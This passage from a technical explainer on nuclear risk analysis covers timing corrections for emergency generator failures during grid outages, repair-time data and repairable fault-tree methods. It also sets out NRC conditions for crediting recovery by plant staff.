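The failure rate cancels, so the ratio is the average of $S(t+4)$ over the day, divided by $S(4)$. With Johnson and Ma's curves for 1997–2023, the results are:

| Outage category | $S(4)$ | Average of $S(t+4)$ | Ratio $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.223 | 0.057 | 0.26 |
| Switchyard | 0.265 | 0.094 | 0.35 |
| Plant | 0.347 | 0.172 | 0.50 |
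| Weather | 0.587 | 0.343 | 0.58 |

For a failure rate of 0.001 per hour, the static model gives a damage probability of 0.0053 after a grid-related outage, and the exact calculation gives 0.0014. After a weather-related outage, the static model gives 0.014 and the exact calculation gives 0.008.

The ratios differ because grid outages usually end before a late generator failure can cause damage. A generator failure at hour 12 leads to damage at hour 16 if power has not returned. By then the nonrecovery probability for a grid outage has fallen from 0.223 at four hours to 0.037, a factor of six. For a weather outage it has fallen only from 0.587 to 0.317, so a late failure is still more than half as likely to lead to damage as an immediate one.

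The correction therefore changes the apparent relative importance of the outage categories as well as the total. When each category is weighted by how often it occurs at a running reactor, weather accounts for 48% of the damage in the static version of this example and 59% in the exact one. The share from grid outages drops from 13% to 7%.

### How the ratio varies

Generators are more likely to fail in the first hour of running than in any later hour. Using Buell's two-part failure rate instead of a constant one makes more of the failures come early and raises the ratio to 0.32 for grid outages and 0.62 for weather outages.

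With two working generators, the ratio is lower because the blackout starts only when the second generator fails. If both fail independently at a small constant rate, the time of the later failure has density $2t/24^2$, so that failure is more likely to come late in the 24 hours. The ratio is then 0.15 for grid outages and 0.49 for weather outages.

The correction applies only to failures that happen while a generator is running. *System Study* (Ma, 2025) estimates that the emergency power system at an average US reactor fails during a 24-hour mission with probability 0.0018. A separate calculation, which covers only failures at the start and excludes failures of the generators' cooling, gives 0.0006. If about a third of failures happen at time zero and the rest are multiplied by the grid ratio of 0.26, the combined ratio is about a half.

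### Shortcuts that understate the risk

The risk can also look too small if every generator failure is placed at the middle of the mission, 12 hours after the loss of the grid, instead of at time zero. For grid outages this gives $S(16) = 0.037$, about a third below the correct average of 0.057. The nonrecovery curve is steepest at the beginning, so failures in the first few hours raise the average more than failures in the last few hours lower it.

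The 24-hour mission time is another simplification. Rodi (2012) writes in *Algorithms for Incorporation of Dynamic Recovery* that analysts generally assume workers can bring in replacement equipment within a day. On the fitted curve, a quarter of weather-related outages last longer than that, so the generators may still be needed. If the example's generator had to run for 72 hours instead of 24, the probability of damage would rise by less than 20% for grid outages but by more than 80% for weather outages. Rodi argues that the industry needs to revisit the 24-hour figure after Fukushima, where blocked roads and wrecked infrastructure kept help away. The NRC handbook for judging plant events has guidance on mission times longer than 24 hours.

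### The convolution correction in SAPHIRE

NRC analysts run their plant models in a program called SAPHIRE. Rebuilding every model around exact failure times would be a large task, so the program keeps the static cut sets and multiplies them by a correction factor. Knudsen, Wood and colleagues (2017), in *Convolution correction factor adjustments on static PRA models for event assessment*, describe the three calculations:

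1. Calculate the cut set in the usual way, with every running failure at time zero.
2. Calculate the exact probability by integrating the generator failure models together with the offsite power curve.
3. Divide the exact result by the static one to get the correction factor.

In the example with one generator and a grid outage, the first calculation gives 0.0053, the second gives 0.0014, and the factor is 0.26.

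Buell gives the rules the program needs to add the right factor to each cut set. The factor depends on which nonrecovery event the cut set contains and how many of its generators, from one to four, fail while running. A common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables several generators, gets the same factor as the failure of one generator. This makes sense if the generators all stop at about the same time, because none keeps running to delay the blackout.

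A factor is valid only for the failure times used to calculate it. This matters when the NRC assesses a defect that inspectors found at a plant, because the analyst changes the failure probability of the defective component. Suppose a generator has a worn bearing and would run for only five hours on average, a failure rate of 0.2 per hour. It would almost certainly fail within the day, and probably early, so the correct factor for a grid outage is 0.52 and the probability of damage is 0.11. An analyst who kept the old factor of 0.26 would get a probability of 0.057, about half the correct value.

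The old factor can also overstate the risk. If a slowly clogging fuel filter would stop the generator after 20 hours, damage would come at hour 24. The correct factor is then $S(24)/S(4) = 0.019/0.223$, or about 0.085, and the old factor would make the risk three times too high. Knudsen and colleagues give this as the reason for having SAPHIRE recalculate the factor automatically. Buell reports that in 2015 the NRC's models were moving to automatic factors, which also update whenever the generator failure data change.

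The alternative is to evaluate the whole integral directly. Rodi wrote a program to do this for the South Texas Project, a plant with three generators per reactor. The estimated probability of a blackout long enough to cause damage fell by about 88% when both grid recovery and generator repair were credited. That figure includes the benefit of recovery itself, so it cannot be compared with the factors above, which correct only the timing.

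### How long a generator repair takes

The example assumed that nobody repairs the generator. To include repair, an analyst needs a second nonrecovery curve, and the evidence for it is weaker than for offsite power. *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events 1997–2014* (Bower and Schroeder, 2016) had no data on repairs under real emergency conditions and instead used 1,093 records of how many hours generators were unexpectedly out of service.

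Wierman (2013), in *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events 1998–2012*, had fitted an earlier set of the same kind of data, covering July 2003 to December 2012. The best fit was a Weibull curve,

$$R(t) = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{t}{18.89}\right)^{0.67}\right],$$

where $R(t)$ is the probability that the generator is still out of service $t$ hours after it failed. An exponent below 1 means that the repair rate falls as the outage goes on. Wierman also estimated a curve for a plant that has lost two generators and needs only one of them back:

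| Hours since failure | One generator failed | Two failed, one needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.869 | 0.800 |
| 4 | 0.702 | 0.580 |
| 8 | 0.570 | 0.427 |
| 12 | 0.478 | 0.332 |
| 24 | 0.309 | 0.178 |

In most outages, waiting for the grid is much more likely to restore power than repairing a failed generator. After four hours, a failed generator has a 30% chance of being back in service, compared with 78% for a grid connection lost in a grid-related outage.

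The two-generator column comes from a simulation in which staff work on only one machine and choose the one with the shorter repair 80% of the time. The four-hour value would be $0.702^2$, or 0.49, if they always chose correctly, and $1 - 0.298^2$, or 0.91, if they always chose wrongly. Weighting these values 80% and 20% gives 0.58, which matches the table. The 80% is an assumption about how well staff can diagnose two broken generators during a blackout, and it cannot be tested with outage records.

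The records have other weaknesses. Wierman's data are monthly totals for each generator, so two short repairs in one month would look like one longer repair, and a repair that ran past the end of the month would look like two shorter ones. The hours also come from a plant with grid power, where staff can wait for parts and follow normal procedures. In a blackout they would hurry, but failing lights and many other problems would slow them down, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

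Bower and Schroeder's later Weibull fit is almost the same, with a four-hour value of 0.72. It matched the records well at short and moderate times but not for the longest repairs, where a lognormal curve did better. They warn against using the Weibull for the slowest few percent of repairs, but this limitation hardly matters for a window of four to twelve hours. The laboratory now publishes the repair curve in its regular reports on diesel generators, such as Ma's *Enhanced Component Performance Study* (2023).

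### Combining repair with the return of the grid

The grid operator begins work when the grid fails, but a crew can't start repairing a generator until the generator fails. If the last generator fails at hour 8 and damage follows at hour 12, the crew has four hours, and the correct nonrecovery probability for the repair is $R(4) = 0.70$. A static model that measured both recovery times from time zero would use $R(12) = 0.48$ and overstate the chance of repair.

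With two generators, the first to fail may already have been under repair for hours when the second fails. Rodi's program can credit that earlier work or assume that all repairs start only when the last generator fails. According to Buell, the NRC models treat repair as a separate event outside the convolution.

If repair and the return of the grid are independent, the probability that neither happens in time is the product of their nonrecovery probabilities. In the one-generator example, the average probability that a weather outage lasts longer than the window is 0.343, and the probability that the repair also takes longer than the window is 0.702. The product is 0.24, so repair cuts the risk by 30%. O'Leary and colleagues assume independence in their benchmark.

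Power recovery and generator repair are not independent when the same event delays both. Floodwater, for example, can ruin a generator and also keep line crews away from the plant. Suppose that one in five of these blackouts involves a flood that delays both recoveries beyond the window, while the overall probabilities of late recovery stay at 0.343 for power and 0.702 for the generator. The probability that both recoveries come too late is then 0.29 instead of 0.24. In the worst case, every power outage that outlasts the window also prevents the repair, and the probability is 0.343, the same as with no repair at all. The repair data can't show how strong this link is, because they come from routine outages of individual generators.

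Recoveries can also share staff, which is one reason analysts limit how many they credit in the same sequence. Restoring offsite power may require electricians in the switchyard, and they may be the same people who would repair the generator. If they spend the first two hours of the four-hour window in the switchyard, only two hours are left for the repair. The generator's nonrecovery probability then rises from 0.70 to $R(2) = 0.80$, and the combined probability rises from 0.24 to 0.27. If the switchyard work takes all four hours, the plant gets no benefit from the repair.

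## Fault trees in which failed components are repaired

Nuclear blackout models usually treat a generator's failure as permanent and add any repair as a separate event. In a repairable fault tree, every component has a distribution of repair times as well as failure times, so it can fail, return to service and fail again.

The usual ways of solving a fault tree don't work when components can be repaired, because failures must overlap in time to bring the system down. A pump that fails on Monday and returns to service on Tuesday doesn't contribute to a system failure on Friday. A state-based model of the system also has cycles, because repairs return it to earlier states, so a sequence of failures and repairs can be arbitrarily long. The analyst has to follow the system through time, either by solving equations for its states or by simulating it.

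Repair also makes reliability different from availability, because a system that is repaired can fail often and still be working almost all the time. Without repair, every system eventually fails permanently, so its long-run availability is zero and the useful measure is how long it lasts.

### Two components and one repair crew

Suppose a system works as long as at least one of its two components works. Both run all the time, and each fails at rate $\lambda = 0.01$ per hour. A single crew repairs failed components at rate $\mu = 0.5$ per hour, so a repair takes 2 hours on average. Let $T_2$ be the mean time to system failure starting with both components working, and $T_1$ the mean time starting with only one working.

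Without repair, the first failure comes at rate $2\lambda$, after 50 hours on average, and the survivor lasts another 100:

$$T_2 = \frac{1}{2\lambda} + \frac{1}{\lambda} = 150 \text{ hours}.$$

With repair, the state with one working component ends at a total rate of $\lambda + \mu = 0.51$ per hour. With probability $\mu/(\lambda+\mu) = 50/51$ it ends in a repair, which restores full redundancy, and otherwise it ends in system failure. So

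$$T_2 = \frac{1}{2\lambda} + T_1, \qquad T_1 = \frac{1}{\lambda+\mu} + \frac{\mu}{\lambda+\mu}\,T_2.$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$T_2 = \frac{3\lambda+\mu}{2\lambda^2} = \frac{0.53}{0.0002} = 2{,}650 \text{ hours}.$$

Now suppose that one first failure in ten leaves its component permanently unrepairable. The crew still restores full redundancy after each repairable failure, unless the other component fails before the repair is finished. After an unrepairable failure, the system lasts only as long as the survivor, 100 hours on average. Then

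$$T_2 = \frac{1}{2\lambda} + 0.9\left(\frac{1}{\lambda+\mu} + \frac{\mu}{\lambda+\mu}\,T_2\right) + 0.1\cdot\frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

Substituting the numbers gives $T_2 = 61.76 + 0.882\,T_2$, so $T_2 = 61.76/0.1176$, or about 525 hours. The system's expected life is four-fifths shorter because a tenth of component failures cannot be repaired.

Faster repair can't make up for failures that are unrepairable. Doubling the repair rate would raise the mean from 2,650 hours to 5,150 if every failure were repairable, but only from 525 to 559 if one in ten is not. Even instant repair would give just 600 hours in that case. The unrepairable tenth has the same effect as the floor in a nonrecovery curve.

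The availability calculation assumes that every failure is repairable and that the crew keeps working after the system fails. In the long run, the system moves between neighbouring states equally often in each direction. The time with one component down is therefore $0.02/0.5 = 0.04$ of the time with none down, and the time with both down is $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$ of the time with one down. The system is down for $0.0008/1.0408$ of the time, or 0.077%, but it has a 31% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 hours.

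Hiring a second repair crew would halve the downtime to 0.038% but leave the 2,650 hours unchanged, because the second crew has no work until both components are down. The second crew therefore doesn't help if the first system failure causes irreversible harm.

### When a gate resets

A larger tree needs a rule for what each gate does when a failed component is repaired. *A compositional semantics for Repairable Fault Trees with general distributions* (Monti, D'Argenio and Budde, 2019) gives one complete set of rules. For static gates, the rules follow from the gates' definitions. An AND gate recovers as soon as one input is working again, an OR gate when all of them are, and a voting gate when the number of failed inputs drops below its threshold.

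A priority-AND gate fails when its left input fails and then its right input fails, and it stays failed until someone repairs the right input. For the pump that short-circuits only after it has leaked, the leak is the left input and the short circuit is the right. If a mechanic seals the leak after both have occurred, the pump is still shorted, so the gate stays failed. If the mechanic instead repairs the short circuit but leaves the leak, the gate recovers, and a new short circuit makes it fail again.

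If the right input fails first, the gate can't fail until someone repairs that input, even if the left one fails in the meantime. Some earlier papers forbid trees in which a shared cause can make both inputs fail at the same instant, some leave the outcome open, and in others the gate doesn't fail. Monti and colleagues count the gate as failed in this case.

Functional dependency can also be defined in different ways, and the choice matters only if the tree includes repair. Under Monti and colleagues' rules, devices that lose their network bus have not failed themselves, and they work again as soon as the bus does. Under other definitions, the dependent components fail too, so the failure of a bus with four devices would leave a crew with five repairs instead of one.

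Spare gates require the most modeling decisions. If a spare fails while replacing the primary component, the gate switches to another if one is available. Once the primary is repaired, it immediately takes over again and the gate releases the spare. A real operator might prefer to leave the spare running to avoid another switchover, which would require a different model. If two gates share a spare and both are waiting for it when it returns from repair, the model also needs a rule for which gate gets it. This case doesn't arise without repair, because a failed spare never returns.

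### The repair box

Monti and colleagues take the repair box from earlier work by Daniele Codetta-Raiteri. Each box covers a set of components and repairs them one at a time. They define three policies for choosing which failed component to repair next. A priority policy follows a fixed ranking, a first-come policy takes the component that has been down longest, and a random policy picks among the failed components with equal probability. A repair that has started always runs to completion, even if a more important component fails.

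When one crew repairs several components, the order of the repairs can greatly affect how long the system is down. Suppose both components of a redundant pair have failed, and one needs 2 hours of work and the other 20. The pair works again once either is repaired, so the outage lasts another 2 hours if the crew starts with the quick repair and 20 if it starts with the slow one. If the system needs both components, it is down for another 22 hours in either order.

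A component's downtime in such a model is its waiting time plus its repair time. Using repair data that already include time spent waiting for a crew would count the wait twice. Monti and colleagues also treat a repaired component as new, drawing its next failure time from the original distribution. This assumption makes no difference if the failure rate is constant, but it is optimistic for a component that wears out if repair only patches the part that broke.

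### Why the order of simultaneous updates doesn't matter

Monti and colleagues make these rules precise by representing each element of the tree as a small automaton that exchanges signals with other automata. A component's automaton draws a random time to failure and counts down. When the countdown reaches zero, the component fails and its automaton sends a failure signal to the gates above it. The repair countdown starts when the repair box sends a start signal.

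Signals between gates take no time, so one failure can cause several updates at the same instant. If a component feeds two gates, the model doesn't specify which updates first. This kind of open choice is called nondeterminism, and it is a problem for simulation because every step needs a definite probability. A simulator could pick an arbitrary order, but the analyst then has to know that the order doesn't affect the answer.

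When one input to an AND gate recovers at the same moment the other fails, the order in which the gate receives the two events matters. The gate fails briefly and then recovers if it receives the failure first, but never fails if it receives the repair first.

Monti and colleagues prove that this can't happen in their models:

1. Failure and repair times have continuous distributions, so the probability that two countdowns reach zero at exactly the same moment is zero. Every burst of instant updates therefore starts with a single event, which is either a failure or a repair.
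2. A failure signal can trigger only further failure signals, and a repair signal only further repair signals.
3. The only updates whose order could affect the result are a failure and a repair at the same gate. By the first two steps, these never occur in the same burst.

The order the simulator picks affects neither the state in which the burst ends nor any probability calculated from the model. Monti and colleagues call this weak determinism. Their proof covers trees made of ordinary components, repair boxes, and AND, OR and priority-AND gates. It also covers voting and dependency gates, which can be built from the others. They found no general proof for spare gates and instead checked several configurations by computer.

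The theorem guarantees that a tree has only one answer under these rules. The analyst still has to check that the rules match the plant, for instance that a repaired primary takes over from its spare.

### Simulating rare failures

Repairable fault trees quickly become too large to solve exactly. The largest railway model that Budde and colleagues tested has 42 nodes and roughly $7 \times 10^{73}$ states. Simulation doesn't need to list the states, but it is slow when failures are rare. They estimate that measuring a failure probability of $10^{-8}$ to within 10%, with 95% confidence, takes more than 38 billion ordinary simulation runs.

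One remedy is to spend more of the computation on runs that are getting close to failure. One test system, invented for the purpose, has two voting groups, A and B, and fails only when both groups have failed. In the smallest version, group A fails when 4 of its 7 components are down, and group B when 6 of its 8 are. Four components belong to both groups, so there are 11 components, and at least six must be down at once for the system to fail. Failure times are lognormal or Weibull, and repair times are uniform between 0.4 and 0.95 time units. A single repair box covers all the components and gives group A priority.

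The program derives a score for each state from the structure of the tree. With $a$ components down in group A and $b$ in group B, counting no more than the 4 and 6 that matter, the score is

$$12\left(\frac{a}{4}+\frac{b}{6}\right) = 3a + 2b,$$

which reaches 24 when the system fails. A shared component adds 5 when it fails, a component only in A adds 3, and one only in B adds 2. The score ignores how likely each failure is, so the program does trial runs to choose score thresholds that take this into account.

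In the RESTART variant, a run that crosses a threshold upwards splits into copies, which continue independently. Copies that fall back below the threshold stop. Each copy counts for correspondingly less in the final estimate, so the splitting introduces no bias.

Budde and colleagues made ten attempts with each method at estimating the system's unavailability, the long-run share of time it is down. They gave both methods the same computing time and compared the widths of the 95% confidence intervals. The two larger versions of the system need seven and eight components down at once. These are the results for standard simulation and for RESTART with a splitting factor of two:

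| | Six down | Seven down | Eight down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated unavailability | $8.5\times10^{-4}$ | $1.9\times10^{-5}$ | $4.7\times10^{-7}$ |
| Computing time per attempt | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
| Standard: successful attempts | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Standard: mean interval width | $1.4\times10^{-4}$ | $9.6\times10^{-6}$ | none |
| RESTART: successful attempts | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
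| RESTART: mean interval width | $1.2\times10^{-4}$ | $5.1\times10^{-6}$ | $1.8\times10^{-7}$ |

Splitting barely helps for the smallest version, roughly halves the width of the interval for the middle one, and is needed to get any answer for the largest. Even then, half of the RESTART attempts failed, and the widths are averages over only the successful ones. An unsuccessful attempt is easy to misread because the software reports an estimate of zero when no failures occur in the simulation.

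The pattern was similar in the other six case studies, although no single setting was best for all of them. A rare-event method makes it possible to solve a repairable fault tree of moderate size, but the accuracy of the result depends on the repair distributions, which in these studies were chosen to test the algorithms.

### Repair in plant-scale models

A full nuclear risk model can have more than ten thousand gates, far more than these simulations handle. The French utility EDF developed a compromise called Initiators and All Barriers (I&AB). *Introduction and Demonstration of the I&AB Quantification Method as Implemented with RiskSpectrum* (Bäckström, Bouissou and colleagues, 2018) describes a version for RiskSpectrum PSA, a program licensed for use at more than half of the world's nuclear plants.

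The program first finds the minimal cut sets of the static model, as usual. I&AB then replaces the multiplication of probabilities within each cut set with a small repair model. The initiating event, such as a loss of grid power, has its own repair rate, which replaces the fixed 24-hour mission time. All the barriers in the cut set start working as soon as the initiating event happens. A barrier that fails while running can be repaired and fail again. The accident leads to harm if all the barriers are down at once before the initiating event ends. Once it has ended, the plant counts as safe.

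Ordinary repair credit can be too generous because it ignores repeated failure. Suppose the grid fails, the emergency generator stops, and a crew repairs the generator. Olofsson and Olsson (2023) note in *Enhancing Realism in a Spent Fuel Pool PSA* that a static model then treats the plant as safe, even though the grid is still down and the generator could stop again.

Bäckström and colleagues test the method on three components. S1 normally runs, S2 replaces it if it fails, and S3 runs if both are down. Each fails at a rate of 0.0001 per hour while running. These are the probabilities of system failure within 10,000 hours:

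| Mean repair time | Exact | Static, 24-hour mission | I&AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $5.0\times10^{-9}$ | $5.8\times10^{-6}$ | $1.0\times10^{-8}$ |
| 10 hours | $5.0\times10^{-7}$ | $5.8\times10^{-6}$ | $1.0\times10^{-6}$ |
| 24 hours | $2.9\times10^{-6}$ | $5.8\times10^{-6}$ | $5.7\times10^{-6}$ |
| 100 hours | $4.9\times10^{-5}$ | $5.8\times10^{-6}$ | $9.9\times10^{-5}$ |

The static result doesn't depend on the repair time. It is more than a thousand times too high for one-hour repairs and eight times too low for hundred-hour ones. The I&AB result is always too high by a factor of about two, because the method starts S2 and S3 together and counts failures in either order, although S3 can only fail after S2.

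That safety margin depends on having enough repair crews. S1 fails about once in 10,000 hours. The chance that S2 then fails before S1 is repaired is about $\lambda/\mu$, and the chance that S3 fails before either of the others is repaired is about $\lambda/(2\mu)$. With ten-hour repairs this gives $0.001 \times 0.0005 = 5\times10^{-7}$, which matches the exact column. The factor of 2 is there because two crews work at the same time. With one crew, the last step would be $\lambda/\mu$, the exact result would double, and I&AB would have no margin left. The method treats repairs as independent, so it has no equivalent of a repair box.

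Bäckström and colleagues allow for a repair queue after a common-cause failure. If one cause disables $n$ components, they assume a repair time $n$ times as long as for a single component. In their plant models, this raised the results by a median of 7% and at most 28%, compared with assuming that the whole group takes no longer to repair than one component.

They also modelled the power supply of a data centre, which is small enough for a detailed dynamic calculation. That calculation gave a probability of $9.2\times10^{-4}$ of losing power to the servers within 10,000 hours, compared with $9.6\times10^{-4}$ from I&AB and $2.7\times10^{-3}$ from the static method. I&AB also ranked the cut sets differently from the static method, so anyone using the static model to decide which component to improve would be misled.

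Three real plant models, which were altered for confidentiality, have no exact answers to compare with. The two methods nearly agreed for a 24-hour accident, but for a 192-hour accident I&AB gave as little as a fifth of the static result. The two 192-hour cases are not quite equivalent, because 192 hours is the upper limit in the static model and the mean in I&AB, and 37% of exponential durations exceed their mean. (The paper says 27%, which must be a slip.) This difference raises the I&AB result, so the reduction from repair is probably larger than the comparison suggests.

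The reduction depends on an assumed repair rate. Bäckström and colleagues gave every component that fails while running the same mean repair time of 20 hours. They allowed no repair for most components that fail to start, because they lacked reliable data. In one case they allowed repair for a single important human-error event, and the estimated accident frequency fell by a factor of more than eight.

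### How much depends on the repair times

A pilot study of a spent-fuel storage facility shows how sensitive the results can be. In *Leaving mission times backstage and taking repair into account* (2018), Olsson applied I&AB to the risk that the pool water boils. Boiling starts about a week after cooling is lost, and the fuel is uncovered about three weeks later, so repair is the obvious defence.

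The existing static model required cooling to work for 30 days and gave some components a probability of failed repair between 0.01 and 0.5. Slides from Lloyd's Register, where Olsson worked, put the number of basic events with repair at fewer than 20 out of more than 1,200. The probabilities came from a survey that had asked only whether staff could finish each repair within seven days. I&AB needs a mean repair time, so Olsson tried several ways of supplying one:

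| Mean repair times | Time available | Boiling frequency relative to the static model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or 30 days for components with repair in the static model, no repair for others | none | 13 |
| The same, with 30 days for all others | none | 11 |
| The same | 7 days | 1.9 |
| Judged for each type of component, 8 to 336 hours, with 30 days for others | 7 days | 0.15 |
| The same, with 7 days for others | 7 days | 0.056 |
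| Converted from the static probabilities, 1 to 125 hours, with 30 days for others | 7 days | 0.013 |

For the same plant and seven-day deadline, the result ranges from about 1/75 of the static value to nearly twice that value. The high values come from treating "within seven days" as a mean repair time of seven days, which implies that 37% of repairs take longer.

The lowest value in the table looks far too optimistic because Olsson appears to have converted the chance of missing the repair deadline into a mean repair time incorrectly. If 1% of repairs miss a seven-day deadline and repair times are exponential, the mean is $168/\ln 100$, or about 36 hours, but Olsson gives 1 hour. For a 50% chance of missing the deadline, the mean should be 242 hours, but Olsson gives 125. Olsson seems to have calculated how long an exponential process with a seven-day mean takes to reach a given probability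 of repair. An even lower result, about a millionth of the static value, uses the same converted times with a 30-day deadline and has the same problem.

The results based on judged repair times don't have this problem. They suggest that realistic repair would lower the estimate by a factor of 7 to 18, if the judged times are right.

### Where the repair times come from

The operators of the storage facility have since replaced those rough judgments with a more systematic estimate. In a second paper titled *Enhancing Realism in a Spent Fuel Pool PSA* (2024), Olsson and Olofsson describe how. They selected 188 failures that mattered most to the result and dropped 35 for which repair didn't apply or was already modelled elsewhere. For each of the rest, they divided the repair time into five parts:

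- detecting the failure
- diagnosing it and deciding what to do
- waiting for maintenance staff to arrive
- finding the root cause
- carrying out the repair and restarting the system

They estimated these times from interviews with operators and maintenance staff and from the maintenance department's records of estimated repair times. When a backup pump fails after the main one, its repair time includes the time staff spent diagnosing the first failure and switching to the backup, but not any time the backup ran, since the pool was being cooled then.

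With the new times and I&AB, the estimated boiling frequency fell by 98% for equipment failures inside the facility, by 38% for floods and by 14% for fires. The facility has two cooling trains, and repair is very effective at preventing boiling as long as one of them still works. Fires and floods that damage both trains account for most of the remaining boiling frequency. Olsson and Olofsson attribute the 98% reduction mainly to the calculation method and partly to crediting more repairs. They also found that organisational changes that shorten repairs could be as valuable as new safety equipment.

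The estimates are still largely people's judgments of how long a job should take, which are weaker evidence than records of how long it took. Olsson and Olofsson leave the number of repairs staff can do at once, the availability of spare parts, and the uncertainty in the times to later work. If one crew served both trains, repairs would have to queue, and the 98% would probably shrink.

In *Investigation of Repairability of Failures in PRA (Project DIOR)*, a Nordic study, Sparre, Håkansson and colleagues (2022) instead looked for measured repair times in failure reports for pumps, diesel generators and batteries at Swedish and Finnish plants. The reports give both the total downtime and the hours of actual work. For 216 pump failures, the downtimes were implausibly long for the faults described, with a few extreme values that nobody could explain. Sparre and colleagues therefore used the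 hours of work and added an assumed waiting time of 4 hours for simple fixes by the shift crew and 8 hours for repairs by maintenance staff.

The waiting time is thus a guess, and it matters when the deadline is short. With an eight-hour wait, no repair finishes in the first eight hours, whereas with an exponential repair time averaging 20 hours, as in Bäckström and colleagues' plant models, a third do. The difference is small for a pool that takes a week to boil.

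Many of the reported failures were found in routine tests, when staff are under less stress but also have less reason to hurry. US guidance recommends using only failures from real demands or similar conditions, but Sparre and colleagues found too few such failures. *Component Repair Times Obtained from MSPI Data*, a study of American pumps and diesel generators, partly addresses the problem of motivation. Its data come from a performance programme in which long outages can bring more regulatory oversight and affect a plant's insurance rating, so operators want to return equipment to service quickly.

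For pumps that stop while running, Sparre and colleagues found that a lognormal curve fits the repair times better than an exponential. They still expect analysts to prefer the exponential because it is simpler. In a trial model of a spent-fuel pool, crediting pump repair lowered the risk of the affected sequences by a factor of four.

Another Nordic project, PROSAFE, compared I&AB with two alternatives, an expanded fault tree and a simulation tool. *Prolonged Available Time and Safe States* (Authén, 2022) reports that the three methods gave similar results, though the results differed more as the timing dependencies became more complicated. Including repair in the model mattered more than the choice of method, and modelling it for a few failures would probably be enough in most cases. Authén lists better data on repair times, including the effect of spare parts, among the remaining tasks.

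Data are scarcest for common-cause failures, which matter most in a redundant system. Sparre and colleagues examined 47 of these failures among pumps. In 46 of them the pumps failed together, so no pump kept running while a crew worked on another. In 21 events, the shift crew could restore the pumps with a simple action, such as correcting a valve line-up. Another 21 involved severe damage that required repairing or replacing a whole pump or a large part of one. The other 5 fell between these extremes.

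A single repair rate fits such a mixture badly. Suppose half of the failures take 5 hours to fix on average and the other half take 100 hours. The mean is then 52.5 hours, and an exponential with that mean gives a 4% chance that the pumps are still down after a week, while the mixture gives 9%. At 24 hours the single rate overestimates that chance, giving 63% compared with 40% for the mixture.

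## When nuclear analysts may credit recovery by plant staff

A spent-fuel pool takes about a week to boil, so analysts can reasonably assume that staff will repair much of what fails. Staff in a reactor accident may have only a few hours. In its handbook for judging plant events, the NRC allows recovery credit only if the analyst can show how the recovery would happen. If a test shows that a pump would not have started at any time in the past month, for example, the analyst estimates how much the defect raised the risk of core damage, which depends partly on whether staff could have got the pump running during an accident.

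### The conditions for credit

The NRC takes its main conditions from the ASME/ANS standard, which requires analysts to show that a recovery is plausible and feasible in the particular accident sequence. The analyst has to answer questions such as these:

- Would alarms or other cues tell staff in time that they need to act, and on what?
- Is there enough time to diagnose the fault, fix it, restart the system and restore cooling? Would the crew know how much time they have?
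- Is there a procedure, and does the crew train for it often enough?
- Are enough people with the right skills on site, with tools, spare parts, lighting and a line to the control room?
- Could they reach the equipment and work there despite heat, flooding, radiation, chemicals or extreme weather?
- Would the support systems that the recovery needs, such as electrical power, still be working?

A "no" answer to any one question normally rules out credit for recovery. The NRC allows exceptions for a simple job that skilled workers can do without a procedure, and for a known fault that they can quickly diagnose and fix, but the analyst has to document the reasons.

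The same action can qualify for credit in one accident sequence and not in another. Staffing, for example, varies with the time of day, and the emergency organisation is not expected to be fully in place until an hour after the plant declares an alert. A job that needs several specialists may therefore be impossible at thirty minutes but feasible at three hours.

Analysts can easily overlook the support systems that recovery depends on. Reconnecting a plant to the grid usually means closing large circuit breakers, which need battery power. Most NRC models now credit grid power that returns after the batteries are flat, unlike when Buell described them in 2015. The NRC warns that this may be wrong for plants that have no other written method of closing the breakers that staff are trained to use.

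Whether staff can recover equipment that is out for maintenance depends on the stage of the work. They can often return a pump to service at any point during a routine test, but not while it is disassembled. If a pump is out of service for 30 hours and disassembled for 20 of them, and an accident happens at a random time in that period, there is a two-thirds chance that even a skilled crew couldn't recover the pump.

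When staff did repair the failed equipment, the NRC also asks analysts to consider how long the repair took, whether staff were under time pressure, what difficulties they had, and what basis there is for assuming they would be faster in an accident. Analysts also consider when staff first realised they could do the repair, because staff may have put it off while a redundant pump was available. If a repair took ten hours but eight of those were spent waiting, it is weak evidence that an urgent repair would take ten hours, and it doesn't show how well staff would work under pressure.

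### Why most repairs get no credit

The NRC's standard plant models leave out the repair of most components because core damage would usually occur before staff could finish, and they might not have the parts. Emergency procedures also seldom cover repair and generally direct operators to use other equipment first, so an analyst would have trouble showing that staff would attempt it.

Offsite power and emergency generators are exceptions because analysts have records of how long past outages and repairs lasted. Without such records, analysts normally use human reliability analysis, which works reasonably well when a procedure describes the task. If the procedure tells an operator to open a valve with a hand wheel, the analyst knows the steps, where they are done and roughly how long they take.

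"Repair the pump" is too vague to count as a task here, because the pump may have a tripped breaker, which takes minutes to reset, or a seized bearing, which could take days to replace. The NRC therefore tells analysts not to use human reliability methods to estimate the chance of a successful repair when they don't know what caused the failure. Records of past repairs avoid this problem because they include easy and hard faults roughly as often as they occur. The NRC accepts either method for replacing a fuse, since some fire procedures call for it, spare fuses are usually at hand and the job is quick.

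After a real failure, the analyst often knows the cause. The NRC then allows the analyst to estimate human reliability for that specific repair, adjusted for what happened when staff carried it out. In one NRC illustration, operators fail to repair a pump with probability 0.1, and the repaired pump fails to start with probability 0.002, so the total failure probability is about 0.102. The chance that the repaired pump fails to start adds little here, but it would matter for equipment that often fails to start.

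Giving no credit for repair is a cautious convention, not an estimate of how often repair would succeed. A model without repair treats every common-cause pump failure as permanent, but Sparre and colleagues found that a simple action by the shift crew could have fixed nearly half of the failures in their study.

### Comparing the time available with the time required

NRC analysts can estimate human error with a method from 2022, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA). The method divides a task into noticing cues, understanding the situation, deciding what to do, carrying it out and coordinating between teams. The analyst estimates the probability of a failure in each of these that applies and combines them into $P_c$, the probability that the crew gets the task wrong. A separate probability, $P_t$, covers the chance that the crew does everything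 right but takes too long. The human error probability is

$$\text{HEP} = 1-(1-P_c)(1-P_t).$$

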